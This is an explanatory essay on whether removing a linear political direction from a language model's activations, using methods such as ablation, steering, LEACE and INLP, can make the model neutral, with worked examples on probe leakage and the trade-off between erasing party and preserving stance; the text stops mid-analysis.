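# Can removing a linear concept direction make a language model politically neutral?

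## What it means to remove a political direction from a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, converts text into long lists of numbers and does arithmetic on them to predict the next word. Some of these numbers vary with the politics of the text. For example, tweets by Republican and Democratic senators produce slightly different numbers, and the difference is consistent enough that a simple formula can often identify the senator's party. Removing a political direction means editing the numbers while the model runs so that the formula can no longer identify the party. The hope is that the model will then treat left and right alike.

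### The vector that passes through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model starts by looking up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024 and that turns up often in the political work, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. A small neural network, the MLP, then works on what has gathered at this position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

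new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better a token's stored vector matches, the more likely that token is to come next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so an edit at a middle layer can change the final answer. The edit can also fail, because a later layer can write the removed information back if it remains elsewhere in the vector or at other tokens.

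The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or representation. Some researchers instead use the smaller vectors that single attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) produce before adding them to the stream, and the same geometry applies.

### Reading a concept off a line

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, usually scaled to length 1. An activation's projection measures how far it points along the direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. For the activation (5, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. If the projection rises and falls with a concept, such as how conservative a text is, the concept lies at least roughly along that direction.

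Nothing guarantees that a concept behaves this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong claim, that models represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The strong claim is false, because several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim is hard to refute, so it doesn't help much with any particular concept. Results also depend on how a concept is labelled. In one example from the survey, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations. Linear methods were 62–75% accurate when the stones were labelled "black" or "white", and 99% accurate when they were labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. The same problem arises in politics, since the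 party of an author, the slant of a sentence and a politician's voting record are three different labels, and a direction for one need not be a direction for the others. The survey does list political perspective among the concepts with evidence of a linear representation.

Researchers find such lines with a probe. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, they run texts through a trained model, record its activations, and train a separate classifier to predict a label from them. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, for instance, prompted models to write a statement in the name of each of 552 US politicians. As labels, they used scores from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) that political scientists compute from roll-call votes. They then fitted a linear regression from activations to scores,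 penalizing large weights to limit overfitting, and tested it on politicians left out of the fitting. A linear probe of this sort predicts from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the fitted weights form a vector, which is the political direction.

A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also use products and other curved functions of the entries. Suppose liberal texts produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and conservative texts produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum separates the two groups, because both average to (0, 0). Multiplying the two entries does separate them, because the product is 1 for liberal texts and −1 for conservative texts.

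Accuracy, the share of items a probe labels correctly, means little unless it is compared with the share of the largest class. If Democrats wrote 70% of the tweets, a probe that always answers "Democrat" is 70% accurate. The other common score is AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. If two Republican tweets score 3 and 1 and two Democratic tweets score 2 and 0, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

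In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the political scientist Wendy Tam (2026) asked the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B to name the party behind each of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and it got 64.4% right. A linear probe on the same model's activations reached an AUC of 0.945. The two scores can't be compared directly, because tweets with no political content (Tam mentions a senator's yearly "Happy Festivus") lower accuracy more than AUC. Suppose each party wrote half the tweets, a third of each party's tweets are of that kind, and a probe gives those the same middling score while sorting the rest perfectly. Its accuracy is then about 83% and its AUC about 0.94. In this invented example, the probe's accuracy is still about 19 points higher than the model's. Tam takes the gap between probe and model as a sign that the model encodes more about party than it reports. Part of the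 gap must also come from training, since the probe learned from labelled tweets and the model was given none.

A probe can also score well even if the model doesn't use the information. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes detected a property of sentences that the models' training task gave them no reason to track. Probes, especially nonlinear ones, can memorise their training examples, so researchers shuffle the labels and check how well the probe still does.

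### Three ways to edit an activation

Researchers can do several things with a direction once they have it, and people often call all of them "removing bias" without distinguishing between them. Suppose again that the direction is (0.6, 0.8), with higher projections meaning more conservative, and that the average activation is (5, 5) for right-leaning texts and (1, 3) for left-leaning ones.

| Edit | What it does | Right-leaning average | Left-leaning average | Projections afterwards |
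|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (5, 5) | (1, 3) | 7 and 3 |
| Ablation | sets the projection to zero | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 and 0 |
| Steering | adds a multiple of the direction, here −1 | (4.4, 4.2) | (0.4, 2.2) | 6 and 2 |
| Midpoint edit | sets the projection halfway between the groups | (3.8, 3.4) | (2.2, 4.6) | 5 and 5 |

Steering may well change what the model writes, but it doesn't erase any information. It moves both groups left by the same amount, so the gap between them is still 4, and a probe needs only a new threshold to tell them apart.

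Ablation and the midpoint edit both close the gap between the two groups. Ablation sets every activation's value along the direction to zero, while the midpoint edit sets it to the midpoint between the groups, replacing an activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, where u is the direction and b the midpoint. In this example neither group has a value near zero, so ablation gives the later layers activations unlike those they received in training. Karvonen and Marks (2025) report this problem in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, where they tried to remove the influence of race and gender on hiring decisions. Ablation damaged Google's Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. With the midpoint edit the models still worked, but they scored one to four points lower on a general knowledge test.

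In the table, the two averages after ablation are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). They still differ, so a new linear probe could use the first entry alone to help tell the groups apart. The same is true after the midpoint edit. Each edit disables one linear formula but not all of them. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that an edit disables every linear formula exactly when the groups end up with the same average activation.

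### Neutral answers and neutral representations

"Neutral" can describe what a model writes or what its activations contain.

Output neutrality means that the text a model writes is even-handed. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no system can fully achieve it, because the centre is itself a position and staying silent tends to help whichever side is stronger, but they still think approximations are worth having. Any claim of output neutrality therefore needs a test. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes one in which as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the approval rate should be equal across the sides.

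A model is representationally neutral if probes cannot recover political information from its activations. The result depends on the kind of probe, the layer and the labels, so a claim of representational neutrality needs to specify all three.

It's easy to assume that the second kind of neutrality brings the first. It doesn't, and the reverse fails as well.

A model can hold plenty of political information and answer fairly. When a user asks about the minimum wage, for instance, it can give supporters' and opponents' cases, each in terms that side would accept. To do this, it needs to represent which side makes which arguments. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) reports a real example. When prompted about the Heritage Foundation, the instruction-following Llama 3.1 8B calls it a conservative think tank and lists its positions without adopting them. A model without information about what either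 side believes would probably do worse on Stray's test.

A model's answers can also favour one side when a probe can't predict the user's party from its activations. For example, a model might end every answer about wages by recommending a higher minimum wage, whoever asks and however they phrase the question. If its activations contain no information about the user's party, a probe trained to predict party from them can't do better than chance. A probe detects differences between texts, so it can't detect a lean that is the same on every text. The midpoint edit could produce such a lean. It gives every activation a projection of 5, and if the later layers turn a 5 into mildly conservative prose, every user gets mildly conservative prose.

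Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop race and gender from influencing interview decisions, and they say explicitly that their edit need not erase the underlying concepts. In hiring, that influence can be measured by checking whether the same CV gets the same decision under two names, but an essay on abortion has no comparable decision to count.

### From gender to politics

The idea of deleting a direction became well known through *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016). They studied word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word the same vector in every context. In an embedding trained on Google News, the step from "man" to "woman" was close to the step from "king" to "queen", which is useful, but also to the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker", the stereotype in the paper's title. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed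 the difference between the two vectors in each of ten word pairs, such as she–he and mother–father, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among these differences.

Their repair had two steps. "Neutralize" subtracts the gender projection from words that ought to have no gender, such as "nurse", and rescales the result to length 1. "Equalize" adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutralized word is equally distant from both. They noted that equalizing this pair erases a difference in usage, since English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one.

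The method for removing a gender direction from word embeddings leaves gender in place for words like "queen", which are gendered by definition. It therefore needs a list of words that should be neutral, and for gender people can more or less agree on one. It is much harder to decide whether words like "tax" and "border" should be politically neutral. The choice is harder still in a transformer, because activations change with the sentence and an edit applied at every token affects all of them.

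People still want to try it on politics, partly because slanted models may influence their users. Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which talking to such a model shifted people's opinions and decisions. US government purchasing rules are another reason. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to write into new contracts that language models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A vendor facing that clause might like an edit that needs no retraining and only one subtraction per layer. But the memorandum concerns a model's outputs. It suggests evidence such as tests with paired political prompts, and it tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over model weights. A federal buyer usually couldn't check for a political direction, and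 the memorandum doesn't prohibit a model from having one.

The question is whether removing the political direction from a model's activations, or steering the model along it, makes the model neutral in either sense. Researchers can prove mathematically what a linear edit guarantees about the representation. Experiments that erased information about gender and race show how much of that information a newly trained probe can recover. For politics, researchers have trained probes on several models and audited what models write. They have also ablated and steered the direction during generation to see how the output changed, and compared one model's activations and answers before and after the training that made it sound balanced.

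## What linear erasure guarantees and what it leaves behind

No linear formula can predict party from a model's activations if and only if the average activation is the same for each party. The proof is short and also shows the limits of this guarantee.

### Why equal averages defeat linear probes

Each text has a label, 0 for left-leaning and 1 for right-leaning. A linear probe gives the text's activation x a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a number. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the probe is trained to minimize the average loss. If w is zero, every text gets the same score, which is a constant guess. *LEACE* calls activations linearly guarded when, for every convex loss function, no linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A loss function is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never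 higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared error, the usual losses for training linear probes, are both convex.

Suppose the two groups have the same average activation, m. A linear probe's average score is then w·m + b in both groups. Because the loss is convex, each group's average loss is at least as high as if every text received this score. Giving every text the same score is a constant guess, so no linear probe can beat the best constant guess.

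Now suppose the averages differ, and let δ be the right-leaning average minus the left-leaning one. Under cross-entropy loss, the best constant guess gives every text the same probability p of being right-leaning. At that guess, where all the weights are zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ. This isn't zero, so moving the weights slightly in the direction of δ produces a probe with lower loss than the constant guess.

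*Oracle LEACE*, a blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, shows that p(1 − p)δ is also the covariance between the activation and the label. The averages are therefore equal exactly when the covariance is zero.

The guarantee covers a linear classifier's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose one entry of the activation is 0 for every left-leaning text, −1 for nine in ten right-leaning texts, and 9 for the remaining tenth. Both groups average 0, so the entry is linearly guarded, and a logistic regression trained on it gives it a weight of zero. Yet the rule "anything below −0.5 is right-leaning" is correct for all the left-leaning texts and 90% of the right-leaning ones. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that anyone who calls a concept "guarded" needs to state how strongly. Equal averages in a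 sample, the failure of one trained probe, the failure of every linear classifier and full statistical independence are four different conditions, and LEACE is designed to meet the weaker ones.

### The LEACE formula

Many edits equalise the averages. Replacing every activation with zeros would do it, and would destroy everything else too. Among all edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant vector, LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change:

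r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ)

- x is the original activation and r(x) the edited one.
- μ is the average activation over all texts, left and right together.
- Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together.
- Σ^(1/2) is its square root, the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself.
- Σ^(+1/2) is the pseudoinverse of that square root. It reverses the effect of Σ^(1/2), except along directions in which the activations never vary, where it returns zero.
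- P is a projection. It keeps the part of a vector that lies along Σ^(+1/2)δ and discards the rest.

To fit the eraser, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and computes μ, Σ and δ. Applying it to a new activation x requires no labels. The edit first subtracts μ from x and multiplies the result by Σ^(+1/2). This multiplication, called whitening, rescales the space so that the activations have the same variance in every direction and their entries are uncorrelated. P then picks out the part of the whitened activation that lies along the difference between the groups. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) returns that part to the original units, and the edit subtracts it from x.

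With more than two groups, P covers several directions, at most one fewer than the number of groups. With two groups the formula reduces to something easier to picture:

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / w·δ] δ

Here w is the weight vector of the best least-squares probe. The erasure subtracts a multiple of the mean difference δ, and the probe's score determines that multiple. People who "delete the probe's direction" instead subtract along w, which in general points in a different direction from δ.

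### Deleting a probe's weight vector is not linear erasure

In a simple example, activations have two entries. The first rises with how conservative and how formal a text is, and the second rises with formality alone. Within each party, the entries are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so the within-group covariance is [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. The parties are equally common, the mean difference between them is (1, 0), and μ is (0, 0).

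When the groups follow bell curves of the same shape, the AUC of a direction depends on the gap between the groups along it, divided by the spread within each group and by √2. Along the mean difference, the gap and spread are both 1, so the AUC is about 0.76. The best linear probe has weights (1, −0.8). The second entry contains no information about party, but subtracting 0.8 times its value cancels much of the formality in the first. The gap stays at 1 while the spread falls to 0.6, so the AUC rises to about 0.88.

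Deleting the probe's direction gives every activation a projection of zero onto (1, −0.8), which makes that probe useless. The rest of each activation lies along (0.8, 1), where the parties are still 0.8 apart with a spread of about 1.71. A new probe trained on what remains gets an AUC of about 0.63.

| Edit | The activation (2, 1) becomes | AUC of a new linear probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
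| None | (2, 1) | 0.88 | 0 |
| Delete the probe's direction | (1.27, 1.59) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Delete the mean difference | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| LEACE | (0.8, 1) | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Deleting the mean difference equalises the averages, but it wipes out the first entry, formality included. LEACE instead replaces the first entry with its best linear prediction from the second, which is 0.8 times the second entry. This removes the party gap, keeps the formality, and changes the activations about half as much. The ablation in the opening table failed for the same reason that deleting the probe's direction fails here. It removed the direction (0.6, 0.8), but the two averages differed along (4, 2).

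Before LEACE, a common remedy was to repeat the deletion. INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection, fits a linear probe, deletes its direction, fits another probe to what is left, and continues until new probes fail. In the two-entry example, the second round deletes everything. INLP can also remove more than necessary in a real model. *LEACE* compared the two methods on part of speech (noun, verb and so on, with 18 tags in all) in BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in missing words. After twenty rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one, while LEACE prevented this by removing 17.

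Deleting that much makes it hard to tell what caused any change in the model's behaviour. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with random deletions and found that, in two of three cases, the random deletions hurt the model's performance on its main task more than INLP did. Neither LEACE nor deleting the mean difference had this problem.

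Researchers have also used the number of rounds to measure how many directions a concept occupies, but that doesn't work either. Jin and colleagues built data in which the label depends on a single number, then mixed the coordinates in a reversible way. In the original coordinates, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With each mixture they tried, it took at least two rounds in every run. If someone counts rounds and concludes that politics occupies thirty directions in a model, that number may depend as much on the coordinates as on politics.

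LEACE can damage features other than the one it erases, because it minimises the total change without protecting any particular feature. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers, with two of the features pointing in opposite directions along one axis. Erasing one of these two with LEACE lowered its detection AUC from 0.85 to 0.50 and roughly doubled the error in reconstructing the other. If two features overlap without sharing an axis exactly, a linear map can delete one and keep the other, but it has to amplify some activations, by a factor of at least 2.3 when the cosine between the features' directions is 0.9. A political direction may well overlap with others, such as religion or region, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that erasure will preserve them.

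The guarantee also holds only for the texts used to fit the eraser. The estimated averages are slightly off for new texts, so a probe may do better than chance on them, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

### Traces that equal averages miss

In the formality example, the two groups were bell curves of the same shape that differed only by a shift, so once their averages were equal, no probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell them apart. Real groups can differ in more than their averages.

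Suppose one entry of an activation records a text's topic, with 1 for guns and −1 for abortion, and the other records its position, with 1 for "restrict" and −1 for "permit". In American politics, the left roughly wants to restrict guns and permit abortion, and the right wants the reverse. Left-leaning texts are therefore at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and right-leaning texts are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These are the same four points that a weighted sum could not separate in the earlier discussion of probes. If each party writes equally often about both topics, both averages are (0, 0). The mean difference is then zero, so P has no direction to project onto and LEACE returns every activation unchanged. The party can still be recovered exactly from the product of the two entries, which is 1 for left-leaning texts and −1 for right-leaning texts.

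EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* derives the smallest edit that brings covariance with the label to zero when the eraser can be any function of the activation, including a nonlinear one. These texts already have zero covariance with the label, so that edit changes nothing here either. A linear probe trained only on the gun texts would also identify the party perfectly from the position alone, which is a case of conditional leakage.

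Real political text follows the same pattern as this artificial example. Whether wanting to restrict something is left or right depends on what is being restricted, and much of what makes a text partisan is a similar combination of stance and subject.

Groups can also differ in spread. Suppose an entry averages 0 for both parties, with a standard deviation of 1 for one party and 3 for the other. Linear probes again have no difference in averages to use. But a rule that assigns any value more than about 1.57 from zero to the wider group, and the rest to the narrower one, is right for 88% of the narrower group and 60% of the wider one, or about 74% overall when the groups are the same size.

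An image's class can remain recognizable after linear erasure. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) applied LEACE to image datasets, making the average image the same for every class. In the example they print, the ship is still easy to recognize. Neural networks trained on the edited images learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, regardless of their design or size.

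Quirke and Belrose also extend the theorem. If the groups have the same average for every product of up to N entries, then no probe built from such products can beat a constant guess. Equal averages of the entries themselves are the case N = 1. Matching the groups on products of two entries as well would handle both invented cases above, since topic times position averages 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the squared value averages 1 in the narrow group and 9 in the wide one. But for any N, groups that match on products of up to N entries can still differ on products of N + 1. For example, a third entry could record tone, with 1 for sincere and −1 for sarcastic, where sarcasm reverses the meaning of a stated position. If each party's possible combinations are equally common, the parties have the same average for every entry and every product of two entries, but the product of all three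 identifies the party exactly.

Quirke and Belrose conclude that the known methods for quadratic erasure, which targets products of two features, are unreliable. QLEACE, the exact method they derive, applies a different transformation to each class, and the difference between the transformations can reveal the class. Two modern image networks trained on QLEACE-edited pictures learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and finished below that of networks trained on the original pictures.

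Label-dependent linear erasure carries the same danger. EleutherAI shows that if the eraser knows each text's label, the smallest edit moves each of two equally large groups half the mean difference towards the other. Suppose one entry of the activation is always a whole number, and its average is 0.6 higher for right-leaning texts than for left-leaning ones. After the edit, every left-leaning value ends in .3 and every right-leaning value in .7, so anyone can tell the groups apart by the decimals. Plain LEACE can't cause this problem because it applies one fixed function to every activation, and no function of the activation alone can add information about the label.

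Other researchers have tried to erase nonlinear traces directly. The method in *MANCE* (2026) repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the activations towards its decision boundary. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), erasure by training against nonlinear probes is often incomplete, and nonlinear methods have come with few guarantees. That paper proposes training an encoder to produce a version of the activation that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that version plus the concept's value. The guarantee depends on how well training achieves this independence. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting against every nonlinear probe is infeasible without badly damaging the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activation could contain the concept information in encrypted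 form.

### How a concept comes back in later layers

Traces like these matter more because the rest of the network is nonlinear. Suppose an MLP with just two units receives the guns-and-abortion activations, which LEACE leaves unchanged. One unit adds topic and position and replaces a negative result with zero. The other does the same with the signs reversed. The two outputs sum to 2 for every left-leaning text and 0 for every right-leaning one. If the MLP adds this sum to the residual stream along some direction, the stream again has a direction for party, and a linear probe one layer later classifies every text correctly. Two such units can also turn the difference in spread into a difference in averages. Nobody has shown that Llama computes party this way, but the computation needs few units, and a real MLP layer has thousands.

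Attention can also restore the erased information. Suppose a user mentions being a lifelong Republican, and a researcher edits only the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. The activation at "Republican" still holds the information, and attention in the next layer can copy it to the last position. Editing every position at that layer prevents this only if the eraser works at every position. An eraser fitted on last tokens is guaranteed to equalise the average activations only at last tokens.

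*Amnesic Probing* (2020) measured this kind of recovery in BERT by using INLP to remove part-of-speech information at one layer, running the remaining layers, and training new probes on them. When the input included the word in question, removal at any of the first seven layers lowered later probes' accuracy by only about 6 to 13 points, while removal in the upper layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. When the word was masked, leaving only its context, the pattern reversed. After removal at the second layer, later probes reached only 33–42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag.

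A likely explanation is that the word itself remains identifiable after the edit, so later layers can recompute that "table" is a noun. Political text contains many words that indicate party in the same way, so an edit can equalise the party averages at one layer and still leave "Heritage Foundation" identifiable.

LEACE's answer is concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. The order of the steps matters, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, and erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may no longer fit. Scrubbing therefore works upwards:

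1. Run the labelled texts to the first layer and fit LEACE on the activations there.
2. Apply the edit.
3. Feed the edited activations through the layer.
4. Fit a new LEACE eraser on what comes out, apply it, and continue to the top.

*LEACE* tested this with part of speech on Meta's early LLaMA models and on Pythia, a family of open research models. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Scrubbing raised it from 0.69 to 1.73 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. For the largest Pythia, scrubbing raised it from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than ignoring context and predicting from word frequencies (2.66). A cruder eraser that also equalises the averages, but ignores correlations between entries, raised LLaMA's score to 3.24. Much of that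 increase therefore came from the eraser itself rather than from the loss of part-of-speech information.

At some layers, LEACE also made the activations grow until the model's output broke down. Blending it with the cruder eraser, which never lengthens a vector, fixed this.

Scrubbing gives the linear guarantee at the input to every layer, at least for the texts used in fitting. A layer could still rebuild the concept from a nonlinear trace and use it before the next edit.

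### The output layer is not linear either

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) found a flaw in the argument that editing the activation after the last layer would avoid these problems. Earlier work on erasure had made this argument because the only remaining step, comparing the activation with each vocabulary token's stored vector, is linear.

They first prove a result for yes-or-no classifiers. Suppose a linear classifier sorts the edited activations into two bins, and somebody then guesses gender or party from the bin. The sorting and the guess together amount to one linear rule with a threshold, so if such rules can't predict the concept, the bins can't either. When the two groups are equally common and no linear rule is more than 1 percentage point more accurate than guessing, the groups' "yes" rates can differ by at most 2 points under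 any linear yes-or-no classifier. This guarantee requires the limit on accuracy, and equal averages alone aren't enough. In the lopsided example with the values −1 and 9, the same threshold would put 90% of one party in the "yes" bin and none of the other.

The protection fails when a classifier has more than two possible outputs. Suppose a classifier sorts the four kinds of text about guns and abortion using four labels, one for each combination of topic and position. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the two entries, with weights such as (1, 1) for "guns, restrict" and (−1, −1) for "abortion, permit". Each score has the same average for both parties. But the classifier outputs the label with the highest score, which is a nonlinear operation, and that label identifies the topic and position, which together reveal the party. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for any data that straight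 cuts can divide into regions containing only one group each.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both results on short biographies. They used BERT to turn each biography into an activation, then removed gender with RLACE, an earlier linear eraser. Afterwards, linear probes predicted gender no more than 2% better than guessing the majority. The predictions of classifiers trained to tell one profession from another, for 15 pairs of professions, revealed little about gender. But when the researchers trained classifiers to choose the labels that would reveal the most about gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of the gender information.

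A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, far more than eight labels. But the multi-label classifiers in the experiment were adversarial, built to recover gender. The theorem shows that a leak through the output layer is possible, but not that an ordinary model has one. There is some reason to expect a leak of political information, because Republicans tend to write "death tax" where Democrats write "estate tax", and information about the writer's party helps a model predict which term comes next.

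### Whether linear erasure is enough in practice

Defenders of linear methods reply that the information a probe can find matters less than the information the model uses. *LEACE* cites research describing networks as storing features in linear subspaces, and suggests that nonlinear erasure may therefore be unnecessary.

A probe is trained on the edited activations to find whatever information remains. The model's own layers were trained on unedited activations, and they don't adjust after the edit to use what is left. EleutherAI relies on this reasoning when it recommends label-dependent erasure mainly for models that will get no further training. The scrubbing results also fit this argument. If LLaMA could have used nonlinear traces of part of speech just as easily, removing the linear part should have reduced its performance much less than it did. The image experiments support the argument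 too, since networks that were free to learn from the nonlinear remainder still learned more slowly from it.

Party may be a harder case than part of speech, though. The argument works best for a concept that the model computes once, writes along a direction, and afterwards only looks up. A model can infer party anew at many points from a topic and a position, or from a name in the prompt, and it needs that information to write about politics. If a frozen layer learned to combine this information during its original training, it can still do so after the edit. BERT's recovery of part of speech also occurred without retraining after the edit.

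The reply also fails once someone trains the model further, as people routinely do with open models. *LEACE* leaves open whether training would get around the erasers by storing the concept nonlinearly. Only tests of edited models with newly trained linear and nonlinear probes can settle the question for political party. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), which proposes its own eraser, reports nonlinear leakage separately for this reason. It presents its results as an improvement at equal linear leakage, not as complete removal.

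## When party is correlated with what the model must keep

When LEACE removes party, it removes whatever differs on average between Republican and Democratic texts, and much of that difference is in content. The two parties' supporters take different positions, raise different subjects, live in different places and differ in religion, and a model has to represent all of this to write about politics competently.

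Among legislators, party and position are nearly the same thing. Roll Call's *Vote studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Senate Republicans voted together an average of 96% of the time on party unity votes in 2025. The University of Texas at Austin's *Party Unity Scores 1954-2002* defines these as votes on which a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other, so the figure excludes votes on which most members of both parties agreed. The big tax law of 2025 passed with no Democratic votes.

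Voters are more mixed. Pew Research Center's *Religion, partisanship and ideology* reports that 77% of highly religious White Americans are Republicans or lean that way, while 68% of the least religious White Americans lean Democratic. Among Black Americans, about three-quarters of both the most and the least religious side with the Democrats. Among Faith First Conservatives, a group that Pew Research Center (2026) describes as having especially conservative social values, 97% of those who voted in 2024 chose Trump. Party is also linked to place, and that link changes over time. YouGov finds that the most rural parts of the country have moved sharply away from the Democrats over ten years.

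The party labels used to find Tam's partisan direction don't separate a partisan tone from support for a tax cut. Positions on different topics are also linked inside language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a model on one political topic, tests its stance on six others, and tries to reduce the effect of that training on the other topics.

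### Why an edit can't satisfy both guarantees

Let W be 1 if a text supports a policy, say a border wall, and 0 if it opposes it. Let Z be 1 if the author is a Republican and 0 if a Democrat. The association between them, β, is the share of Republican texts that support the wall minus the share of Democratic texts that do. If the shares are 90% and 10%, β is 0.8.

There are three things one might want from an edit:

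- Republican and Democratic texts have the same average activation, so party is linearly guarded overall.
- Republican and Democratic texts with the same stance also have the same average activation, so party is linearly guarded within each stance.
- Supporting and opposing texts have different average activations, so a linear probe can still detect stance.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, Haijun He and colleagues prove that no edit can satisfy all three conditions unless β is zero. If the second condition holds, a party's average depends only on its mix of supporting and opposing texts. That mix is 90 to 10 for Republicans and 10 to 90 for Democrats, so the parties' averages can be equal only if supporting and opposing texts have the same average, which means the edit has removed the linear trace of stance.

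The formal version uses the law of total covariance. For an activation x after the edit,

Cov(x, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of texts that support the wall. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark opposing and supporting texts. Within each group, c is the covariance between activation and party, ρ is the Republican share, and μ is the average activation.

1. The first two terms average the covariance inside the two stance groups. The last term is the part that arises because the groups differ both in their average activation and in their share of Republicans.
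2. Guarding party overall makes the left side zero.
3. Guarding party within each stance makes c₀ and c₁ zero.
4. Only the last term remains, and it must be zero too. Both stances occur, so q(1 − q) isn't zero. Party and stance go together, so ρ₁ − ρ₀ isn't zero either. That leaves μ₁ = μ₀, and equal averages leave a linear probe for stance nothing to use.

Without step 3, the last term of the equation is not zero if stance survives LEACE. Because LEACE guarantees that the overall covariance is zero, the within-stance covariances have to cancel that term, so at least one of them is also not zero. A linear probe can therefore predict party among texts that share that stance, which is conditional leakage.

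More thorough erasure doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a nonlinear eraser, such as the one in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, made activations fully independent of party. He and colleagues prove that any score computed from those activations would depend on party among texts with the same stance if it still carried information about stance. Researchers in fair classification already knew of this conflict between two standards. One requires predictions to be independent of a person's group, and the other requires this only among people with the same true outcome.

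### Which comparisons get worse

In a hypothetical example, a linear probe scores texts for support of the wall. Before erasure, opposing texts average 0 and supporting texts average 2 in both parties, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. A gap of two standard deviations is realistic for a well-trained political probe, since Tam reports a gap of 1.94 between the parties along her direction.

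| Texts | Opposing average | Supporting average | Party average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Republican, before erasure | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Republican, after erasure | −1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Erasure has to make the two parties' average scores equal. If the gap between supporting and opposing texts stays at 2 within each party, Republican scores must fall relative to Democratic scores by β times that gap, or 1.6.

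How well the probe then works depends on who wrote the texts. When both texts come from the same party, it still ranks the supporting one higher with an AUC of 0.92. When a Republican supports the wall and a Democrat opposes it, their averages are now only 0.4 apart, and the AUC falls to about 0.61. When a Democrat supports it and a Republican opposes it, the gap grows to 3.6 and the AUC rises to about 0.99. If the parties write equally often, pairs with a Republican supporter and a Democratic opponent make up 81% of all comparisons between supporting and opposing texts, and the reverse pairs make up 1%, so the overall AUC drops to about 0.67.

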